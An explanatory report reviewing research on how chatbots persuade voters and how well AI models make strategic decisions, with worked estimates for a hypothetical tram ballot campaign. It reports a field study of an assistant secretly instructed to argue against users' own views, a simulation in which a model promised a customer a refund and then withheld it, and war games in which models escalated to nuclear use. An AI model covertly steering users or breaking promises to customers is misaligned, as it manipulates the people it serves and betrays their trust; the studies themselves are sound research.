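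The election experiments show a similar pattern, though only in what people said they would do. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues found that talking with a model that backed their own candidate raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points and Harris supporters' by 2.4. A model that backed the opposing candidate had no significant effect on either group's stated likelihood of voting. Changes in candidate preference came mostly from supporters of the candidate the model opposed. In Poland, with the standard instructions, only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote, and in Canada neither side's supporters clearly did.

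The tram campaign should therefore choose its outcome before it chooses a model. If most residents like the tram but its supporters rarely vote in local elections, the campaign needs to get them to vote. It should test models on supporters and record something close to voting, such as a completed request for a postal ballot. If regular voters mostly oppose the tram, the campaign needs to change their minds, so it should test models on opponents and ask for their opinions again a month later. Winning over an opponent who is certain to vote changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to the polls changes it by one, so a model that wins over opponents can be the better purchase even if another model would get a somewhat larger number of supporters to vote.

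Choosing the outcome in advance also prevents a tester from picking a flattering one later. The September experiment compared five models on six outcomes, so almost any model could have come first on something by chance. The campaign should not use a ranking by opinion change, such as the one that put Claude above Grok on immigration, to choose a model for getting supporters to vote. The models in the petition experiments had broadly similar effects on action, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to mobilising people with AI may be getting them to have the conversation at all.

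## Measuring persuasion in ordinary use and its effect on votes

Field experiments on human campaigning set the standard that AI has to beat in practice. A campaign leaves a random part of its contact list alone, and researchers compare how the contacted and uncontacted groups vote. Because ballots are secret, researchers either survey individual voters or randomise whole precincts, the small areas for which officials publish results. Surveys work best when they look unrelated to the campaign, so that people don't answer to please it.

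### What human campaigns achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, 40 by earlier researchers and nine of their own. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassers and advertisements.

| Contest and timing of contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
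| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

*Effects on votes or support in percentage points, from the 40 earlier experiments.*

In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact won over about one voter in 800. Most of these estimates measure the effect per person reached, so discarded leaflets and unanswered doors don't fully explain why the effect is so small. Nine new experiments on canvassing, the method most likely to work, did not change this conclusion. With them included, phone calls and canvassing close to a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

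The researchers think this is because most voters already know from party labels whom to support, and by the autumn they have learned anything else they care to remember from the news. Earlier contact can work, but its effect fades. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about six points, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

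One exception is a campaign that runs experiments early to find out which voters it can persuade. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, doing this in one state's presidential race gained the canvassing organisation Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition would have.

Political advertisements also have small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*). Participants watched one or more of 49 campaign advertisements, or an advertisement for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Participants watched the advertisements as part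 of a survey, so the effect on distracted viewers at home is probably smaller. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements in the field, showing them more than 1.1 million times and comparing precinct results. They also found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

The tram campaign faces a different standard because a ballot measure has no party label beside it. In the ballot-measure experiments, mailings about 12 measures changed the vote by about 1.9 points on average. The tram campaign's chatbot would have to beat that effect, while a chatbot for a presidential candidate would have to beat an effect close to zero.

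### An assistant with a hidden instruction

Survey experiments have found AI effects several times larger than these, but in surveys researchers ensure that the conversation happens. To test what happens without that guarantee, Velez and colleagues built an assistant that people could use for anything.

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They paid participants to use the assistant for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and people could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which 28% did at least once during the main experiment. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point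 scale.

On 4 August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- The control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The hidden-persuasion group of 1,422 used the same assistant with a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The open-persuasion group of 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

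The model had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. These choices should have made persuasion easier.

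| Outcome | Hidden, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions on basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

*Effects in the direction the model argued, with 95% confidence intervals.*

About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. The hidden effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.025). None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect. The true effect could therefore be zero, and it is very unlikely to be nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation.

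Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but users might have read the hidden argument weeks before the survey. Some conversations with GPT-4o kept 40% of their effect after a month. If the open conversation did the same, its effect would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the hidden effect. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That group is not random, but the figure also suggests that the effect of a brief mention fades quickly.

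### Few openings and brief mentions

Hidden persuasion largely failed because the assistant seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share who had seen a mention to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

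Most political subjects would have offered fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

The assistant also hedged some mentions of basic income too much for them to count as arguing the assigned side, especially when it was supposed to oppose the policy. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw a real argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for the people the assistant argued with.

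Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, from 0.034 to 0.068, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as effective. The gap is therefore due more to the weakness of the brief mentions and the time that had passed since people read them than to the lack of openings.

Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition did not seem to help. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

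A pilot on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction works better when people are already discussing the subject. In July, the researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media. Some used a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others used a version instructed to be balanced. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The initial shift was five times the effect of a similar covert approach that used brief mentions over eight weeks.

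### The cost of persuading users secretly

A company that gave its assistant such an instruction could lose customers. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction said they were less willing than the control group to recommend it and to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations on each measure. They were also more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent roughly as many messages, though the payments may have kept people who would otherwise have left.

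People would probably notice more if a chatbot argued more forcefully. Participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the open conversation scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat, while the hidden instruction raised the rating by only 0.13. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers shift politically.

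The experiment could overstate what a company would achieve, because participants were paid to hold ten conversations a week, unlike ordinary users, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. It could also understate the effect, because participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand. The instruction was also deliberately restrained, and a determined company could slant the sources that its assistant draws on.

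No one had trained the models specifically to persuade, either. In the 19-model study, such training raised the persuasive effect of open models by about a third. The same proportional gain here would raise the effect from 0.068 to about 0.09 standard deviations, and it would not make politics come up more often. Training a model to steer conversations towards politics might do that, but users would be more likely to notice.

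### How often voters raise elections themselves

A chatbot has far more opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

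Political conversations with AI models rise sharply near a vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Earlier in the year, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised politics' share of conversations by about a fifth. That share was only about 0.5% in this study, mainly because it defined politics much more narrowly than Anthropic did for its 5.75% figure.

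A reader of Free Systems pointed out that the share of conversations about an election can differ from the share of users who have them. Suppose each user holds 80 conversations in the eight weeks before an election. If 0.51% of them concern the election, that is 0.41 per user on average. As many as 41% of users could have had one such conversation, or about 4% could have had ten each. Requests for a voting recommendation are much rarer, at 0.01% of conversations, so no more than 0.8% of users could have made one.

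These calculations apply the September rates to the whole period, so they miss the late surge. They also cover only Claude, and users of ChatGPT or Gemini may behave differently. A proper estimate of reach would require a company to publish the share of its users who discussed the election at least once and how long they spent discussing it.

### When voters ask for advice

Some voters let a chatbot guide their choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, hoping to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going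 through a ballot with ChatGPT. It offered to compare candidates on criteria Johnson chose, but did not offer to say how to vote.

Voters who ask a chatbot for political advice set the aim themselves, unlike those talking to a campaign's chatbot, so the risk is bad advice rather than deliberate persuasion. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that support a user's existing views, leaving the person more confident but no better informed. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

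It is unclear how easily such voters change their minds. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged, and therefore hard to persuade. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. A voter with a settled view of the Senate race may have none about a judge. Human campaigns have also had the most success in contests with little news coverage and no party labels, so a chatbot's answers could matter most there, even if few people ask.

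Measuring how many votes this changes requires a trial rather than anecdotes. Researchers could randomly offer some voters a chatbot for researching their ballot and others the official voter guide, then ask both groups how they voted. The average effect on each candidate's vote would miss changes that cancel out, with equal numbers of people moved in opposite directions. Researchers should therefore also compare how often people in each group departed from their original intention, and how often they chose the candidate closest to the priorities they had stated beforehand. Elliott Ash and co-authors have run one trial of a chatbot for ballot information, but a reader of Free Systems thought it was too small to detect or rule out interesting effects.

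### From conversations to votes

A rough estimate of a campaign chatbot's effect on an election multiplies four numbers:

votes moved = voters × share who hold a conversation × effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a million people will vote on the tram. If 2% of them talk with the chatbot, it raises support among those people by 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, then the tram gains 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 800 votes. The margin changes by 1,600 if all 800 people would otherwise have voted against the tram, and by 800 if they would otherwise have left the question blank.

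| Change to the starting case | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 0.9% hold a conversation | 360 |
| 10% hold a conversation | 4,000 |
| 50% hold a conversation | 20,000 |
| Effect of 3 points | 240 |
| Effect of 20 points | 1,600 |
| 34% of the effect lasts | 680 |
| All of the effect lasts | 2,000 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but reach matters most because it has the most room to grow. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive and whose effects never faded would move 4,000 votes, no more than the original chatbot would if it reached 10% of voters. Even reaching 2% of voters may be optimistic. About 0.9% of the Wisconsin voters texted by an AI system replied, and about the same share of people who saw a paid invitation on Meta's platforms had a conversation.

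The effect in the formula must also be the effect on the people who actually talk, many of whom may support the tram already.

The campaign might send leaflets instead. Mailings about ballot measures have an average effect of 1.9 points per voter. At that rate, sending a leaflet to all million voters would move 19,000 votes, and about 42,000 leaflets would match the chatbot's 800. The chatbot therefore provides uplift only if reaching 20,000 people and talking with them costs less than printing and posting 42,000 leaflets. The chatbot's effect per person reached is about twice as large, at 4 lasting points, but the campaign can send a leaflet to almost any voter.

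A company whose assistant voters already use can reach them more easily than a campaign can. Suppose 200,000 of the million voters regularly use one assistant, and the company secretly has it argue for the tram. Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point already includes people who never saw the argument, so the company would gain the tram 2,000 votes, more than the campaign's own chatbot would. But the confidence interval runs from a loss of 3,200 votes to a gain of 7,400, and the estimate comes from an issue chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change.

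Official results could not confirm the tram chatbot's effect, because moving 800 votes in a million raises support by 0.08 percentage points. If precinct results vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points after accounting for past votes, a trial that randomised precincts would need about 22,500 of them in each group to detect that change.

The campaign can do much better by borrowing the design that Kalla and Broockman used for canvassing. Their canvassers opened every conversation in the same way, identified the voter, and then continued with either a political script or an unrelated one. The tram chatbot could send everyone the same greeting, then discuss the tram with a random half of those who reply and recycling with the rest. If 20,000 people replied, each group would have 10,000. Even if only a quarter of them answered a survey after the vote, the standard error would be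 about 1.4 points, small enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. The campaign would give up half of its persuasive conversations. It would still have to measure reach separately, by counting how many of the people invited replied.

### When both sides use AI

In the tram example, opponents with an equally good chatbot would win back all 800 votes by reaching a different 2% of voters, or 400 by reaching 1%. If both chatbots talk to the same voters, each will probably have less effect than it would alone, because those voters also hear the other side's arguments.

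Extra contact from human campaigns in general elections changed almost nobody's vote, and such cancellation does not explain why. Kalla and Broockman point out that opponents did not know which voters were in the control groups, so they could not have aimed their replies only at voters in the treatment groups.

The two sides are unlikely to reach the same number of voters, and the side that can afford more invitations gains more from the same model. If a company slanted its own assistant, spending more would not help the opposing campaign, which could not reply inside the slanted conversations and might not know they were happening.

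## Testing how well models make strategic judgements alone

Strategic judgement is harder to test than persuasion. The tram campaign can ask thousands of voters what they think, but the chief executive choosing whether to build a factory, buy a rival or launch a new product makes only one decision, and may wait five years for the result. Even then, the result is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, because a recession or a boom can determine whether the factory makes money, however sensible it was to build. Because only one firm makes the decision, there is also no comparison group to show what it would have earned by buying the rival.

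Luck averages out over many decisions, but few firms make enough of them. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two investments 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 190 decisions for an 80% chance of showing that the adviser does better than chance. A firm that makes two such decisions a year would take almost a century to make that many.

Asking experts to grade a model's advice avoids waiting for outcomes, but it measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, cite an earlier study in which a model's ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. They point out that the model and the venture capitalists could share mistaken beliefs about what makes a start-up succeed.

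Researchers have found two better ways to score judgement. The first is to ask models to forecast events that have not happened yet. The outcomes are real, and the model cannot have read about them in its training data. But forecasters usually predict events they do not control, so forecasting does not test how well they choose actions. The second is to use a simulation, where researchers can give many models and people the same decision, then run it again with a different choice to see what would have happened. But a real market may not follow the rules written for the simulation.

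### Thirty ventures seeking money

Csaszar and colleagues tested forecasts of fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where inventors raise money from the public to make new products. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, they asked 19 models and two groups of people which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money. The models and the people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. The summaries left out names, comments and the amount raised so far.

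Each model compared all 435 pairs of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each, and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without using any technology.

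The main score is the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guesses. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. Given the correlation and n, the formula also gives the typical size of d.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error, in places | Pairs in the right order, out of 435 |
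|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6.2 | 344 (79%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 6.6 | 339 (78%) |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9.1 | 291 (67%) |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11.0 | 244 (56%) |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12.0 | 226 (52%) |
| Guessing | 0 | 12.2 | 218 (50%) |

*The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference in rank.*

The 435 pairs come from only 30 outcomes, so the test is smaller than it looks. One project that flops unexpectedly can put up to 29 pairs in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the managers (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor could more easily be chance (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also tends to make the winner look better than it is.

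A second test on 26 new projects partly addresses this. GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, so the models that did well in the first test did well again. No people took part in the second test. Some frontier models did poorly in the first test. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the bottom of the models, and the smallest version of Google's open model Gemma 3 beat the largest. So a firm cannot assume that a model that is good at other work will be good at picking ventures.

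Csaszar and colleagues also ran four models ten times each and found that the repetition brought no gain on average, probably because a model repeats its own mistakes. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs contain only as much information as about 1.1 independent runs (10/(1 + 9 × 0.9)).

An investor may care more about finding the few big winners than about the whole ranking. The researchers therefore added up the money raised by the five projects each forecaster ranked highest and divided it by the money raised by the true top five. The managers scored 85%, about as well as the strong models, while the best investor scored only 50%. But the scores depend mostly on whether a forecaster's top five included both a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised about $911,000, or 78% of the true top five's total.

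The human comparison is weaker than the number of managers suggests. The managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus a chance of a bonus for accuracy, and choosing ventures was not necessarily part of their jobs. Three investors are too few to represent the profession. A venture fund's realistic alternative to a model is an experienced investor who can watch the product video, call the founders and see how fast early pledges are arriving. The experiment shows that the best models of late 2025 made better predictions from a short written description than these managers and investors did, but not whether the models would beat an investor who could investigate.

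### Whether picking winners is strategy

*Can AI Do Strategy?* divides strategic reasoning into four levels. The lowest is predicting what will happen if things continue as they are. The second is estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as expanding a product line, and the third is estimating the effect of an action the firm has never tried. The highest is devising a new account of how a business could work, which opens up actions nobody had considered.

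Ranking Kickstarter projects belongs to the lowest level because the forecasters could not affect the outcome. The chief executive's decision about the factory needs at least the second level, because its result will depend partly on how well the firm builds and runs the factory, and on whether rivals respond by building their own. Kickstarter outcomes are also known within weeks, and the amount a project raises does not show whether its product will succeed.

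Sceptics such as the strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that models learn from what people have already written, while good strategy depends on new theories about cause and effect. If so, a model might rank ordinary ventures well but miss one that changes its industry. Csaszar and colleagues reply that their models beat people on projects that did not exist during training, which should not have happened if the models merely repeated their training data. But they accept that their task may not require the abilities the sceptics describe.

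The reply counters the claim that models can only recall answers, but not the claim that they would fail at the higher levels. The sceptics, though, still need evidence that people are good at this kind of reasoning. Successful founders are poor evidence because nobody counts the equally original theories that failed.

Companies may decide whether to use AI for strategy before anyone settles whether it can do strategy in theory. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The chief executive might hand sales forecasts to a model within a year, because each month's sales show how accurate the forecasts were, but keep control of the factory decision for much longer.

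### Eight years at a simulated battery company

Testing the higher levels requires a task in which choices have consequences. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) used a simulation that business schools already use for teaching. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer type brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices and forecasts sales for both types, and divides a limited research budget between them.

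Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down prices and sales of the established battery. The newer one needs several years of research before many customers want it, but its sales can then grow very fast. Players usually do best by keeping the old business profitable while making modest early investments in the new one. Those who invest too heavily too soon run out of money. The company fires a player who badly misses the sales forecasts or makes a loss three years in a row.

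The models' training data might have included information about the simulation, since its teaching notes are public. The researchers therefore replaced the names of the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the opening briefing. When they asked six models how to win the original simulation, four described it accurately. None gave useful advice when asked about it under its new name.

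One study compared 21 commercial models and 13 open ones with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. By early 2025 several models had passed the student average, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below the student average, although they were better than their predecessors at science questions and conversation.

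The newer models tended to earn high profits from the established battery and invest little in its replacement. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the replacement. The company also fired the newer models earlier, which cut their total revenue.

### How far the score explains the decline

The simulation does not specify whether players should aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald combined three results into one score: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the newer battery in the final year. They rescaled each result so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three.

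Weighting the three measures equally favours growth. Across the models' runs, total revenue and final-year revenue from the newer battery had a correlation of 0.76, so two-thirds of the score measures largely the same thing. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the newer battery, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, the second model scores higher overall, by 0.53 to 0.43. If profit counts for half and the others for a quarter each, both models score 0.55, and any more weight on profit puts the first model ahead.

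A good reason to reward growth is that a company whose main product is in decline may be worth little in its eighth year, however much it has earned, and revenue from the newer battery is a rough measure of its future. But the simulation is designed to teach that successful firms neglect new technologies until it is too late. In a real industry, the new technology may fail, and refusing to invest in it would then be the better decision.

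Misunderstanding the goal explains only part of the result. The researchers also tested the models with an instruction to maximise revenue from the newer battery while keeping the old business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the best earlier models had done without that instruction. Given the same instruction, the earlier models overinvested and lost their jobs much sooner.

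The rankings also depend on whether the company can fire the player. In an easier version where it cannot, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first overall. The previous leader, o3-mini, did noticeably worse. It had succeeded in the harder version largely by pricing cautiously enough to keep its job, rather than by investing boldly in the newer battery. Most of the other recent models still favoured profit over growth in the easier version, so the pattern is real, but newer models are not always worse strategists.

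The student average is a rough benchmark too. The students were taking a course on innovation and disruption, which probably led them to expect the problem the simulation poses. They also played unsupervised, and some of those who played from 2023 onwards could have used AI despite instructions not to. Allen and McDonald treat the students' scores as context rather than a direct comparison.

In March 2026 the project's public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still described a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models". The newest models in the published study date from late 2025, so the study cannot show whether models on sale a year later have the same bias. It also covers only one company facing one dilemma, however many times each model plays.

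*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers much weaker evidence. In its test, CEO-Bench, a model reads conflicting advice from four executives and then moves money between a company's divisions. The researchers ran five small or older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, once on each of 13 scenarios. Overall scores ranged from 64 to 74 out of 100. If a model's score varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 6, so even the 10-point gap between the best and worst models could be due to chance. The researchers also scored the plans by their own rules for what counts as balanced and suitably bold, and didn't check those rules against human executives or business results.

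### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests on public events supply far more outcomes than Kickstarter did. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and AI systems for probabilities on questions such as how many cars a company will deliver, and scores them once the answers are known. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that AI systems were first, fourth and fifth in the site's summer cup on 20 August. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won it.

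Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Its implied standard error is about 3.2 points, so the professionals' true lead could be anywhere from about −6 to +6.5. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

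The winners are mostly specialised systems that search for news, break each question into smaller ones and combine several models' answers. Metaculus's own entries, which add a news search to a general model, have done less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives their places in three earlier cups as 37th of 551, 23rd of 539 and 33rd of 1,130. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems. A chief executive who asks an ordinary chatbot should therefore expect less accurate forecasts than a contest winner would produce.

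The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) on another test, ForecastBench. This result calls for more caution because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

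Some of the test's questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants are given the market price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critique (Dominus, 2026), calculates that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given and none had clearly beaten it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market price, but there is no such price for the chief executive's factory.

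Even an excellent forecaster may be a poor judge of actions. Predicting whether demand for a product will rise next year is ordinary forecasting, but a chief executive deciding whether to build a factory needs to know how profits would differ with and without it. Firms tend to build factories when demand is already rising, so a model could correctly predict that firms which build will earn more, even if building did not cause the extra earnings. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts Alexander consulted expected the gap to close gradually, and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

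The institute is now testing this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times, which the chief executive can't do with a factory. They can then measure how much the decision changed the chance of each outcome and compare that with a model's estimate. The method could show how much less accurate a model is at judging actions than at predicting events.

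Past accuracy is also a poor guide to unprecedented events. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. A firm planning a product for a market that doesn't exist yet could have the same problem.

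### Running a small business for months

Carrying out a strategy also requires making hundreds of small decisions well. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first version, published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average. The one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered.

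The second version lasts a simulated year and also starts with $500. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the models were improving quickly but still missed most of the available profit.

A bank balance is harder to dispute than the battery simulation's composite score, but using it as the score can reward conduct that would harm a real firm. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, which saved money in the simulation. A real shop could lose the customer or face a complaint, but the bank balance reflects those consequences only if the designers simulated them.

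Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real goods and customers in *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to below $800. In a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, the shop mostly stopped losing money, but the companies had also given the model better tools and stricter procedures, so the improvement is not all due to the newer models.

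The office shop had no comparison group, and its customers, many of whom worked for the model's developer, enjoyed trying to trick the model. The test is better evidence of how a model can fail than of how well it would do elsewhere. Most of the decisions, such as setting prices, were also much easier to reverse than a decision like building a factory.

### Crisis and war simulations

Researchers can't run experiments on irreversible government decisions such as launching a nuclear strike, so they use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical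 nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when it faced one.

These results show what the models chose under the simulation's rules. Whether those choices were good depends on the value of each outcome, which the simulation can't determine. A model may win the game by threatening nuclear war to gain territory, but a real leader who took the same risk would be reckless even if the threat worked. There is also no record of real nuclear exchanges to compare with the simulated consequences. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, where a dramatic ending has no real consequences.

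Putting experienced officials through the same crises would show whether models escalate more than people do, but not who was right, since the officials could be too cautious or too aggressive. To better judge the decisions, researchers could agree in advance on the value of each outcome, then replay a crisis many times from the same turn with different actions, as in Freeciv. The results would still depend on how realistic the simulated opponent is.

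In Payne's design, the model predicts its opponent's next move just before the opponent makes it, so the prediction is one part of the test that researchers can score as right or wrong. A model that predicts its opponent's moves well could be useful to a government even if nobody would let it choose the response.

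## Testing whether people decide better with AI advice

A model that judges strategy well on its own may not improve the decisions of the person who consults it. For example, a chief executive may ask how to finance a factory when the real question is whether to build it. The chief executive may also ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

Suppose the chief executive alone would make the right choice in 60 of 100 decisions, and the model in 75. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 45 cases, only the model is right in 30, only the chief executive is right in 15, and both are wrong in 10. The uplift is then:

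extra right decisions = 30 × share of good advice accepted − 15 × share of bad advice accepted

A chief executive who always follows the model makes 15 more right decisions, and one who follows it half the time makes 7.5 more. But one who accepts 40% of the good advice and 80% of the bad gains nothing, because 12 decisions improve and 12 get worse. This could happen if the model's mistakes sound more convincing than its correct answers.

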